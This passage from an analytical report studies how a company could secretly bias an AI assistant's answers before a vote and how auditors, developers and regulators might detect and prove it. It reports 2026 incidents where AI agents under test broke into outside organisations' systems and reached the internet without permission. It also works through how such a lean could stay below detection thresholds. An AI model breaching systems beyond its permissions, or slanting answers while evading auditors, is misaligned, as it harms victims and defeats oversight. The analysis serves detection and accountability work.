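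Blind spots can also be hard to exploit. An attacker who falsifies a motor's speed reading may have to falsify its torque reading too, because the operator knows which combinations of speed and torque are possible. In a standard test model of a power network, an undetectable attack requires between two and six actuators, depending on which generator the attacker targets.

Gain therefore depends on the watcher as well as the act. In the imagined referendum, the lean of 0.10 standard deviations per answer moves the result by 0.6 points, or 0.2 standard deviations. Its trace depends on who is looking:

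| Watcher of the assistant's answers | Trace (standard deviations) | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Sees all 2 million, knows the baseline exactly | 141 | 0.0014 |
| Samples 1,000, knows the baseline exactly | 3.2 | 0.06 |
| Sees all 2 million, but the baseline is uncertain by half a standard deviation | 0.2 | 1 |

Against any competent auditor, the leaning assistant has a very low gain. If nobody collects its answers, they limit the company in no way, and only the outcome could give the lean away. (The table covers only statistical traces, not log entries or leaked instructions.)

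### From a small shift to a visible one

Assume that analysts raise an alarm when a result exceeds the forecast by 2 standard deviations. By chance alone, this happens in 2.3% of contests. An actor who always keeps the trace at 0.2 can then achieve the following:

| Gain | Outcome shift (standard deviations) | Chance of winning an even contest | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 58% | 4% |
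| 5 | 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 10 | 2 | 98% | 50% |
| 15 | 3 | 99.9% | 84% |

With a gain of 10, the outcome moves by 2 standard deviations, large enough to notice about half the time. The trace is still too faint to find, so the shift falls in the attribution gap unless other evidence reveals its cause.

An actor in an even contest has little need for the gap. A shift of 1 standard deviation already wins 84% of the time and seldom causes an alarm, so doubling it adds only 14 percentage points to the chance of winning. The gap matters more to an actor whose side is far behind. If forecasters expect Yes to lose by 2 standard deviations, or 6 points below half the vote, Yes can win only by beating the forecast by that much. Every such victory sets off the alarm, so the last column of the table is also the chance of winning, and the actor has to rely on nobody being able to explain the suspicious result.

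The leaning assistant's effect is far below this range. A shift of 6 points is 600,000 votes, so the assistant would have to change the minds of 30% of its two million users. If the effect grows in proportion to the lean, the lean would have to be ten times as strong, and an auditor who knew the baseline would need only about seven answers to detect the lean.

The attribution gap ends where analysts can separate the intervention from its rivals, and better measurements can close it altogether. The comparison between districts with high and low usage illustrates this. Assume that analysts attribute a shift to the lean when its estimated effect, after they allow for one rival cause, is 2 standard deviations from zero:

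| What analysts can use | Leverage needed for attribution | Attribution gap |
|---|---|---|
| National result only | No amount is enough | Every shift above 2 |
| District comparison; the rival is a scandal that moves all districts equally | 0.67 | None |
| District comparison; the rival is a swing among young voters with half as large a district pattern | 2.4 | 2 to 2.4 |

In the middle case, a lean of 2 points is enough for analysts to identify the cause, even though nobody would find the national result unusual. So an attribution gap exists only if the outcome alarm goes off before analysts can identify the cause. These figures assume that analysts have thought of the right rival.

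### Acting on anomalies alone

A government that tried to close the gap by treating every large anomaly as an attack could end up reacting mostly to chance. Suppose it monitors 500 indicators, such as regional votes, prices and accident rates, and reacts whenever one rises 2 standard deviations above its baseline. Chance alone would produce about 11 false alarms in every period. If a real intervention also raised one indicator by 2 standard deviations, only about one alarm in 24 would be genuine.

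With a threshold of 3 standard deviations, there would be about two false alarms every three periods, but the chance of noticing the real shift would fall from 50% to 16%. Both sets of figures include only false alarms caused by random variation. Scandals, storms and recessions would add many more, because they cause real changes that are not attacks.

*Detection and Mitigation of Attacks on Transportation Networks* (Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, 2018) models this as a game between an attacker who tampers with traffic lights and an operator who has to investigate every alarm. The operator's loss is the congestion the attack causes plus the cost of investigating false alarms. Laszka and colleagues warn that because attacks are rare, the investigations can cost more than early detection saves.

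In simulated road networks, the operator lost much less by setting each detector's sensitivity separately, based on the attacker's likely response, than by using one setting everywhere. The tailored settings sometimes produced slightly more false alarms but considerably reduced the damage from attacks. A government with 500 indicators could similarly watch more closely the few that an attacker would most want to move.

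### A visible shift invites a search

An alarm from the outcome test can prompt a search for traces instead of immediate punishment, so the outcome test and the trace test are not independent.

Suppose that routine checks discover an intervention 1% of the time. If the shift has a 50% chance of causing an alarm, and a search after an alarm succeeds 30% of the time, the chance of discovery is

1 − 0.99 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 16%.

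The actor's trace is no larger than before, but the risk of discovery is 16 times as high. With a shift of 1 standard deviation instead of 2, the risk would be about 6%. In an even contest, the larger shift therefore raises the chance of winning by 14 percentage points and the risk of exposure by 10. It is worthwhile only if the harm to the actor from being exposed is less than about 1.3 times the benefit of winning.

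The alarm may also lead investigators to examine more answers. An auditor who samples 1,000 answers a month might collect 100,000 after a surprising result, if the company has kept them. A lean that left a trace of 0.2 standard deviations in the small sample would leave a trace of 2 in the large one. The later search can therefore catch an actor who planned only for the routine audit. To stay equally well hidden in the larger sample, the actor would have to make the lean ten times weaker.

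The 30% success rate is invented, but past cases give little reason to think it is too low, since neither the outbreak in The Dalles nor the broken centrifuges at Natanz led investigators to a trace. False alarms also take up investigators' time. If investigators can follow up only a quarter of the alarms, the chance of discovery in the example drops from 16% to about 5%.

### Does a smaller attack do more damage?

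If halving the size of an attack more than doubles the time until someone detects it, the smaller attack does more damage in total. This was true of the adversary Ramtin and colleagues analyzed, down to a shift of about 0.1 standard deviations.

Laszka and colleagues found no such benefit in their traffic simulation. They trained a detector on a month of normal traffic at one intersection, where sensors counted vehicles every 15 seconds, and then simulated attacks that changed the lights' schedule by different amounts. Even when set cautiously enough to raise no false alarm in a month of test traffic, the detector took only about an hour to detect an attack that changed 4.4% of the schedule.

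Larger attacks triggered the alarm sooner, but they always blocked more vehicles before detection. Laszka and colleagues conclude that stealth was "essentially pointless in this example".

The result comes from one simulated intersection and one detector, with an attacker who wanted as much congestion as possible. When the alarm sounds, such an attacker loses only the chance to continue. Someone who fears prosecution, or who would lose their gains if exposed, has a reason to keep the intervention small even if that reduces the damage, as the makers of the early version of Stuxnet may have done at Natanz.

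### Winning again and again

An actor who wins 58% of even contests would soon look lucky, but showing that it wasn't luck would take many contests. An observer who only counts wins needs about 240 contests for an 80% chance of detecting the excess, at a 5% false alarm rate. Using margins of victory, which contain more information, reduces that to the 155 calculated earlier.

With larger shifts, the actor's wins become hard to explain as luck after far fewer contests. At 1 standard deviation, the actor wins 84% of the time, and about a dozen contests are enough. At 2 standard deviations, the actor has an 89% chance of winning five in a row, which a fair contestant would do only about 3% of the time.

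The attribution gap is most useful to an actor who needs to win only once, because traces accumulate across contests. To keep the total trace from 25 contests within 0.2 standard deviations, the actor can leave only 0.04 in each, rather than 0.2. With a gain of 10, this reduces the shift in each contest from 2 standard deviations to 0.4, and the expected number of victories from about 24 to 16. Even then, the combined results of the 25 contests are 2 standard deviations above what the forecasts predicted.

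These calculations assume that the analyst knows which contests to combine and which side the actor supported in each. If the actor backs Yes in one country's referendum, an incumbent in another country and an opposition party in a third, the effects have no common direction for the analyst to look for. The analyst would first need something that links the contests, such as a client who profited from all of them.

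### Learning what works

The model also assumes that actors know their own gain. An actor who overestimates it may achieve nothing, and one who underestimates it may trigger an alarm by accident. The PUPPET conversations suggest that an actor could not determine its gain by reading the assistant's answers.

The company could run an experiment first. The lean in the example changes the votes of 3% of users, and detecting an effect of that size takes about 3,400 people in each group. If each person in the leaning group gets one answer, those answers together have a trace of 5.8 standard deviations, which is obvious to anyone who has the list of participants. For a watcher who has all two million answers but not the list, the trace is about 0.24 standard deviations. The experiment would be hard to detect from the answers alone, but it would produce a participant list, code and results, and several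 employees would know about it.

This argument, which is not an empirical finding, suggests that an actor who needs to experiment faces a greater risk than the model implies. But some actors can learn in safer ways, such as reading published research on persuasion, reusing the results of ordinary product tests, or trying their methods on simulated voters. A company that routinely tests different versions of its assistant would have an innocent explanation for almost any experiment.

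### Can small pushes steer a chaotic system?

Some systems seem to offer an enormous gain because tiny disturbances grow into large ones. Researchers disagree about whether an intelligent actor could exploit this. Heninger and Johnson argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (2023) that chaos limits what even a far more intelligent AI system could predict, and therefore what it could plan. They suggest that precise and lasting control over people would be harder if some human behaviour is inherently unpredictable.

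Their research group, AI Impacts, illustrates the limit with an idealised pinball table. The table has three round bumpers, each with a radius of 2 centimetres, set at least 5 centimetres apart. If the ball arrives slightly off course, the curved surface sends it away at a slightly different angle, and the error grows on the way to the next bumper. Each bounce multiplies it by at least

2 × 5/2 = 5.

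An error the size of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 centimetres after 12 bounces, so the ball could miss a bumper. More computing power can't solve this, because nobody can place the ball more precisely than that. A measurement a thousand times finer would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

In the online discussion of the essay *superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter reverses the essay's argument, calling chaotic systems "steerable systems" because someone who knows their state and behavior can direct them with very weak pushes. Others reply that the system follows the plan only while the actor can keep pushing. Other people can also correct the disturbance, and they need much less intelligence to do so if they react faster.

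Both sides can be right, because chaos enlarges pushes and errors equally. Suppose an actor moves the pinball by one unit but knows the ball's position only to within ten units. After any number of bounces, the effect of the push is still a tenth of the uncertainty, as long as both remain small compared with the table. To get high gain from a hidden push, the actor must therefore know the position more precisely than the watcher does. The actor has leverage only if its error is smaller than the push, and the push stays hidden only if the watcher's error is larger.

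Miyoshi and Sun (2022), in *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, tested steering in a famous chaotic model with three variables. Its path circles one of two "wings" and switches between them at irregular intervals. The researchers tried to keep it on one wing, using only noisy observations:

1. Every eight steps, the controller combined its forecasts with a new observation to estimate the current state.
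2. It ran three forecasts, each from a slightly different starting point, about four circuits ahead.
3. If any forecast switched wings, it compared that forecast with one that had not, and used the difference to choose a small push.
4. It applied such pushes in each of the next seven steps and then started again.

Pushes of 0.05 kept the model on one wing in 39 of 40 runs, each lasting more than 100 circuits. The typical error in each observed variable was 1.41, nearly 30 times the size of the pushes. Random pushes did not work, and neither did pushes based on forecasts of less than about two and a half circuits. Pushes of 0.02 succeeded in only 2 of 40 runs, but larger pushes were not always better, since pushes of 0.5 succeeded in only 21. With small pushes, the controller often had to push repeatedly to prevent a switch.

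Miyoshi and Sun's result supports the claim that weak, repeated corrections can steer a chaotic system. It doesn't show that someone could do so unnoticed, which they were not trying to test. Anyone who knew the model's usual behaviour would notice that it stayed on one wing for 100 circuits. It also moved about 0.58 per step instead of the usual 0.96. A watcher with equally good forecasts would notice that predicted switches kept failing to happen, while one without them would see an obvious change in behaviour but no cause.

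There is less evidence for larger systems. Sun, Miyoshi and Richard (2023), in *Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model*, avoided extreme events in another simplified model using partial, imperfect observations. But as *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) notes, the studies that followed Miyoshi and Sun used toy models. Success in a toy model is little evidence that someone could steer the real atmosphere, and even less that they could steer an electorate that rival campaigns are also trying to influence.

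The leaning assistant shifts an average across two million people, so it doesn't depend on chaos or need to predict what any one of them will do. Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of simple chaotic systems can be predictable even when individual events are not, although in more complicated systems the statistics may also change unpredictably. Chaos therefore offers little protection against a broad lean. To gain more than the average effect, the company would have to forecast the campaign well enough to know when a small push would matter, keep intervening, and hope that nobody counteracted its efforts.

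### Speed, intensity and control

Secret operations also face practical limits that the model leaves out. Maschmeyer, in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021), defines subversion as secretly exploiting weaknesses in a system to turn it against an adversary. It promises results at less cost and risk than war. But the operator has to find weaknesses, get into a system that belongs to someone else and stay hidden there, and this work constrains three things:

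- speed, or how soon the operation has an effect;
- intensity, or how severe the effect is and how many targets it reaches;
- control over the system and over what happens as a result.

Maschmeyer argues that improving an operation's speed, intensity or control usually makes the other two worse. A rushed operation, for example, tends to have weaker effects that are harder to control. He used interviews, leaked documents and technical reports to test the theory on the conflict between Russia and Ukraine, which included five major disruptive cyber operations. He concludes that such operations have had limited strategic value at best, although many people expected them to be fast, large and secret at once.

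Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, objects that this verdict leaves out several key factors. Maschmeyer replies in *The Subversive Trilemma in Cyber Conflict and Beyond* (2022) that any operation relying on secret exploitation faces the trade-off, and that such operations tend to become less effective as an actor's goals become more important and urgent. According to a review in Lawfare, his later book argues that cyber operations are often less effective than older forms of subversion.

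If Maschmeyer is right, an actor cannot freely choose a high gain. A referendum has a fixed date, so an outsider who starts late has to accept a weaker effect or less control over it. Starting early leaves time to prepare but gives watchers more data. Control matters particularly to someone working within the attribution gap, because a larger effect than planned can cause alarm that leads to a search.

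The trade-off applies less clearly to a company that adjusts its own assistant. The company does not have to break into anything, it already reaches millions of people, and it can change the answers within a day and change them back. Foreign actors who plant material for the model to learn from have none of these advantages. They can't choose when the model will learn from the material, how strongly it will affect the answers, or which users will see it.

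## Who holds the evidence, and what must be proved before anyone acts?

Evidence about a covert intervention is usually split among several observers who don't share it with each other. For example, anyone can test an AI assistant's answers, but only the company can look up who adjusted the assistant, and nobody can look up how its users voted.

| Observer | Evidence of the act | Evidence of the effect | What is missing |
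|---|---|---|---|
| Users | The answers they receive | Their own opinions and votes | The answers they would have had without the lean |
| Outside researchers | Answers they collect | Surveys and published results | Internal records, and the list of who saw what |
| Social media platforms | Accounts, posts and who saw them | Clicks, shares and time spent | Votes, and payments made elsewhere |
| AI developers | Model versions, instructions and logs | What users do next in the product | Votes, and any use that leaves no record with the company |
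| Governments | Intelligence, bank records, seized documents | Official results | Routine access to conversations |

AI developers are best placed to detect a covert intervention, though a developer that made the intervention itself has a strong reason not to disclose it. Developers also can't see everything. *OpenAI Wants Enterprises to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* (Willing, 2026) explains that some business customers pay for zero data retention, under which OpenAI keeps neither their prompts nor the model's responses. When someone runs an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, on their own computers, its developer sees nothing.

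### Who noticed the intrusions of 2026

In 2026, AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. These incidents show how long a trace can remain in a company's records before anyone recognises it. They are not evidence of how well AI can sway voters, because they were intrusions rather than attempts to change opinions.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal | Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models |
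|---|---|---|---|
| Access began | 11 July | 18 June | April, in the earliest cases |
| First to recognise it | The victim | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Evidence | Security alerts | A review of old agent runs | A review of old test runs |
| Time until then | A few days | Up to 55 days | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest |
| Victim told | Already knew | 10 September | 27 July, for those Anthropic could reach |

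Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, caught an intruder with software that uses a language model to sort real warnings from noise. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes how the company reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. The company knew what the intruder had done, but not who was behind it or which model it used. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they did not distinguish investigators from attackers. The staff used an open-weight model instead.

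OpenAI held evidence that Hugging Face lacked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an alert on 19 July led its staff to the agents' activity, and the next day they connected it to Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, adds that they made the connection when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that it had already done so. Neither company's records had been enough to identify the actor.

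OpenAI could have known something was wrong much earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this behavior was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

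In the Australian case, the victim did not notice the breach. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance system, early on 19 June Canberra time (still 18 June in the United States). Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) takes the rest of the timeline from documents the government released in November. OpenAI's security team had noted the breach by 12 August, after a review covering billions of agent runs. It emailed the agency responsible for Medicare on 10 September, using an inbox for tip-offs from the public, and staff first saw the email about a day and a half later. The Prime Minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email was sent.

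Finding the trace took up to 55 of the 84 days between the breach and the email, and reporting it took at least 29. Better monitoring would shorten only the time to find the trace. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's strategy chief Jason Kwon apologised and said the company had learned to inform others "even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

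Prompted by OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own tests on 23 July and by the next day had found all three incidents, in records that had existed since April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that staff reviewed 141,006 runs, of which six had led to a breach. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything.

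A political lean would be harder to find this way. Those six runs were only about one in 23,500, but each contained something a reader could recognise as a break-in. If each of a leaning assistant's answers looked acceptable on its own, a search for bad answers would find none. An 84-day delay would also matter more, because the winning side in a referendum might already have acted on the result by then.

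### How sure is sure enough?

How much proof someone needs depends on what they intend to do with it. Let p be the probability that the suspicion is correct, b the benefit of acting if it is, and c the harm of acting if it isn't. Acting is worthwhile when p × b exceeds (1 − p) × c, which means

p > c / (b + c).

Ordering a company to preserve its logs is a small burden. If the benefit of saving the evidence would be 19 times the harm of a needless order, a 5% probability of an intervention is enough to justify the order. If throwing out a fair result does three times as much harm as letting a stolen one stand, annulling a vote requires a 75% probability that an intervention changed the result. In the earlier example, a large unexplained break raised the probability of an intervention to about 25%, and the probability that it changed the result is lower, so the break would justify the order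 but not the annulment. A government that punished every large anomaly would act mostly on false alarms.

### The two limbs of Article 5

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction between an aim and an effect. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour. The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". That decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to cause it. A company that breaks the rule risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

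To prove the objective, an authority needs a record of it, such as an instruction to favour Yes, a design document or a message between engineers. Statistics on the answers alone are weaker evidence, as the Hungarian and Spanish audits showed. To prove the effect the article describes, the authority must show that the intervention caused people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A randomised experiment can show this, but an election result cannot, because it does not reveal how people would have voted without the intervention. Because the article covers "a group of persons" and not only individuals, a finding that 3% of users switched sides should count even if nobody can say which 3%.

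Under either limb, the authority must also show that the technique was manipulative or deceptive. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 treat lawful persuasion as outside the ban. If an assistant puts true arguments for Yes first and explains them at greater length, that might well count as lawful persuasion. The strongest argument against that view would be that the company presented the answers as neutral while knowing they were not.

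The harm condition makes both limbs harder to prove. An authority with a leaked instruction still has to show that significant harm was at least reasonably likely, so it needs some estimate of what the lean would do. A strict reader could also take the wording to require that somebody actually made a different decision, even where the objective is proven. The Commission's guidelines are more lenient and require only a plausible causal link between technique, behaviour and harm.

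An authority that relies on the effect must also prove a second causal step, from changed decisions to harm. The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, mention harm to physical or psychological health and to financial interests "in particular", and leave unclear whether a changed vote qualifies. If the harm is that the wrong side won, the relevant figure is the change in the chance of a Yes victory in the referendum, which a 1-point lean raised from 30% to about 42%. Whether that increase makes the harm "reasonably likely" is a legal question that can't be settled with better data.

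### Romania annuls a vote

On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent whom most polls had put below 10%, won the first round of Romania's presidential election with 22.9% of the vote. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount and confirmed the result on 2 December. Four days later, when runoff voting had already begun abroad, it annulled the whole election.

In between, the president had declassified notes from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. They described thousands of TikTok accounts that became active shortly before the vote, about $381,000 that one man paid to TikTok users who promoted Georgescu, and cyberattacks on election systems. Georgescu had declared no campaign spending. In Ruling 32 of 6 December, the court concluded that breaches of electoral law, undeclared money and the opaque use of digital technology had distorted voters' choice and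 given one candidate an unfair advantage.

The court based its decision on traces of intervention and a surprising result, and did not estimate how many votes had changed. Romania's law on presidential elections allows annulment for fraud that could alter which candidates reach the runoff, but the court relied instead on its general constitutional duty to see that the election follows proper procedure.

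A legal test of whether interference could have changed the order of the candidates would have been hard to meet for first place and very easy to meet for second. Georgescu finished about 350,000 votes ahead of Marcel Ciolacu, who came third. To put Georgescu in the runoff, the campaign would have had to win over at least that many people if they would otherwise have stayed at home, or half as many if they would all have voted for Ciolacu. But fewer than 3,000 votes separated Ciolacu from Elena Lasconi, who came second, so almost any campaign that took slightly more votes from one of them than from the other could have decided who faced Georgescu.

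The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, issued a report on election annulments in January 2025. The commission advised that courts should not rely solely on classified intelligence, because the public cannot check it, and should set out the violations and the evidence precisely. It also acknowledged that an online campaign's influence on voters is hard to prove.

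Later inquiries produced new allegations about who had acted. In December 2024, the Romanian news site Snoop reported that tax investigators had found that the National Liberal Party paid for one TikTok campaign that helped Georgescu. The party, which was then in government and had its own candidate, denied that it had meant to promote him. In September 2025, prosecutors charged Georgescu and 21 others over an alleged plan for violent unrest after the annulment, and the prosecutor general described a Russian influence campaign around the election. These are accusations, not court findings. Neither inquiry estimated how many votes shifted.

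Romania voted again in May 2025, but that vote could not show how the annulled election would have gone without the suspected intervention, because the authorities had barred Georgescu from standing and voters by then knew about the annulment.

### What retained logs supply

Logs can supply the trace even months later, as the Australian and Anthropic cases showed. They also preserve answers that outsiders can no longer collect once the company has removed a slant.

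Searching the logs is expensive. OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day to search 50 petabytes of records, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*. It plans to go back to November 2025, and by early October it had notified over 100 organisations. Such a notice does not confirm a breach, according to TechCentral.ie's *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars*. Searching the logs of an assistant with hundreds of millions of users would also intrude on their privacy, since the logs would contain what people asked about their health, money and politics.

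Logs don't cover zero-retention customers or models that run elsewhere. They record what people read but not how they voted. The company that keeps the logs may also be the suspect, in which case an investigator has to trust that it hasn't deleted anything.

The AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep logs for at least six months. Systems intended to influence elections or voting are on the high-risk list, but a general-purpose assistant is not intended for that, even if someone has made it favor one side.

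### What researcher access supplies

The EU's Digital Services Act can give outside researchers records of which users saw what content. Article 40 lets approved researchers request internal data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, if they are studying risks to society such as harm to elections. The detailed rules, which took effect on 29 October 2025, mention data on individual users' exposure to content and the results of platforms' tests of new features on some users. Where such tests exist, researchers could obtain a counterfactual much like that from a held-out group.

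Researchers must show that they are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and persuade a national regulator to request the data from the platform. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes to the request, for instance to protect trade secrets. Researchers who first suspect a covert intervention two weeks before a vote are therefore unlikely to get data before polling day.

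The law covers only services that the Commission has designated, so the provider of any other assistant has no obligations to researchers under Article 40. The article also doesn't require platforms to run experiments. The Commission has had to enforce even researchers' access to public data. In December 2025, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing that access.

### What embedded evaluators supply

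An independent evaluator working inside a company could see model versions, instructions and internal messages while they are still recent. In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which test or analyse AI models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four organisations can receive unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring records, depending on what each evaluation needs. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised.

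Apollo's agreement with OpenAI requires a team of six for four months and limits what they can examine and publish. The team can examine only models and training periods agreed in advance, according to Inc. Russia. OpenAI may ask for confidential material to be removed from the reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

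An earlier review shows why the choice of period matters. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, to analyse its agents' behaviour only from 7 to 13 July. According to OpenAI's own timeline, the agents' unauthorised activity ran from 12 May to 19 July.

A state with legal powers can seek evidence from a company without being invited. California sued OpenAI on the same day the company signed the four agreements, and the state's complaint refers to at least 80 incidents, most of them previously unknown to the public. But a lawsuit usually starts after the harm has occurred, while an embedded evaluator might prevent it.

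For the leaning assistant, the evaluators' assignments matter more than their access. Apollo is to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, but if the company ordered the lean, the model would be doing what its developers intended. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest training run, Goodfire will analyse models during training, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. None of these tasks includes checking a released assistant's standing instructions in the weeks before a vote.
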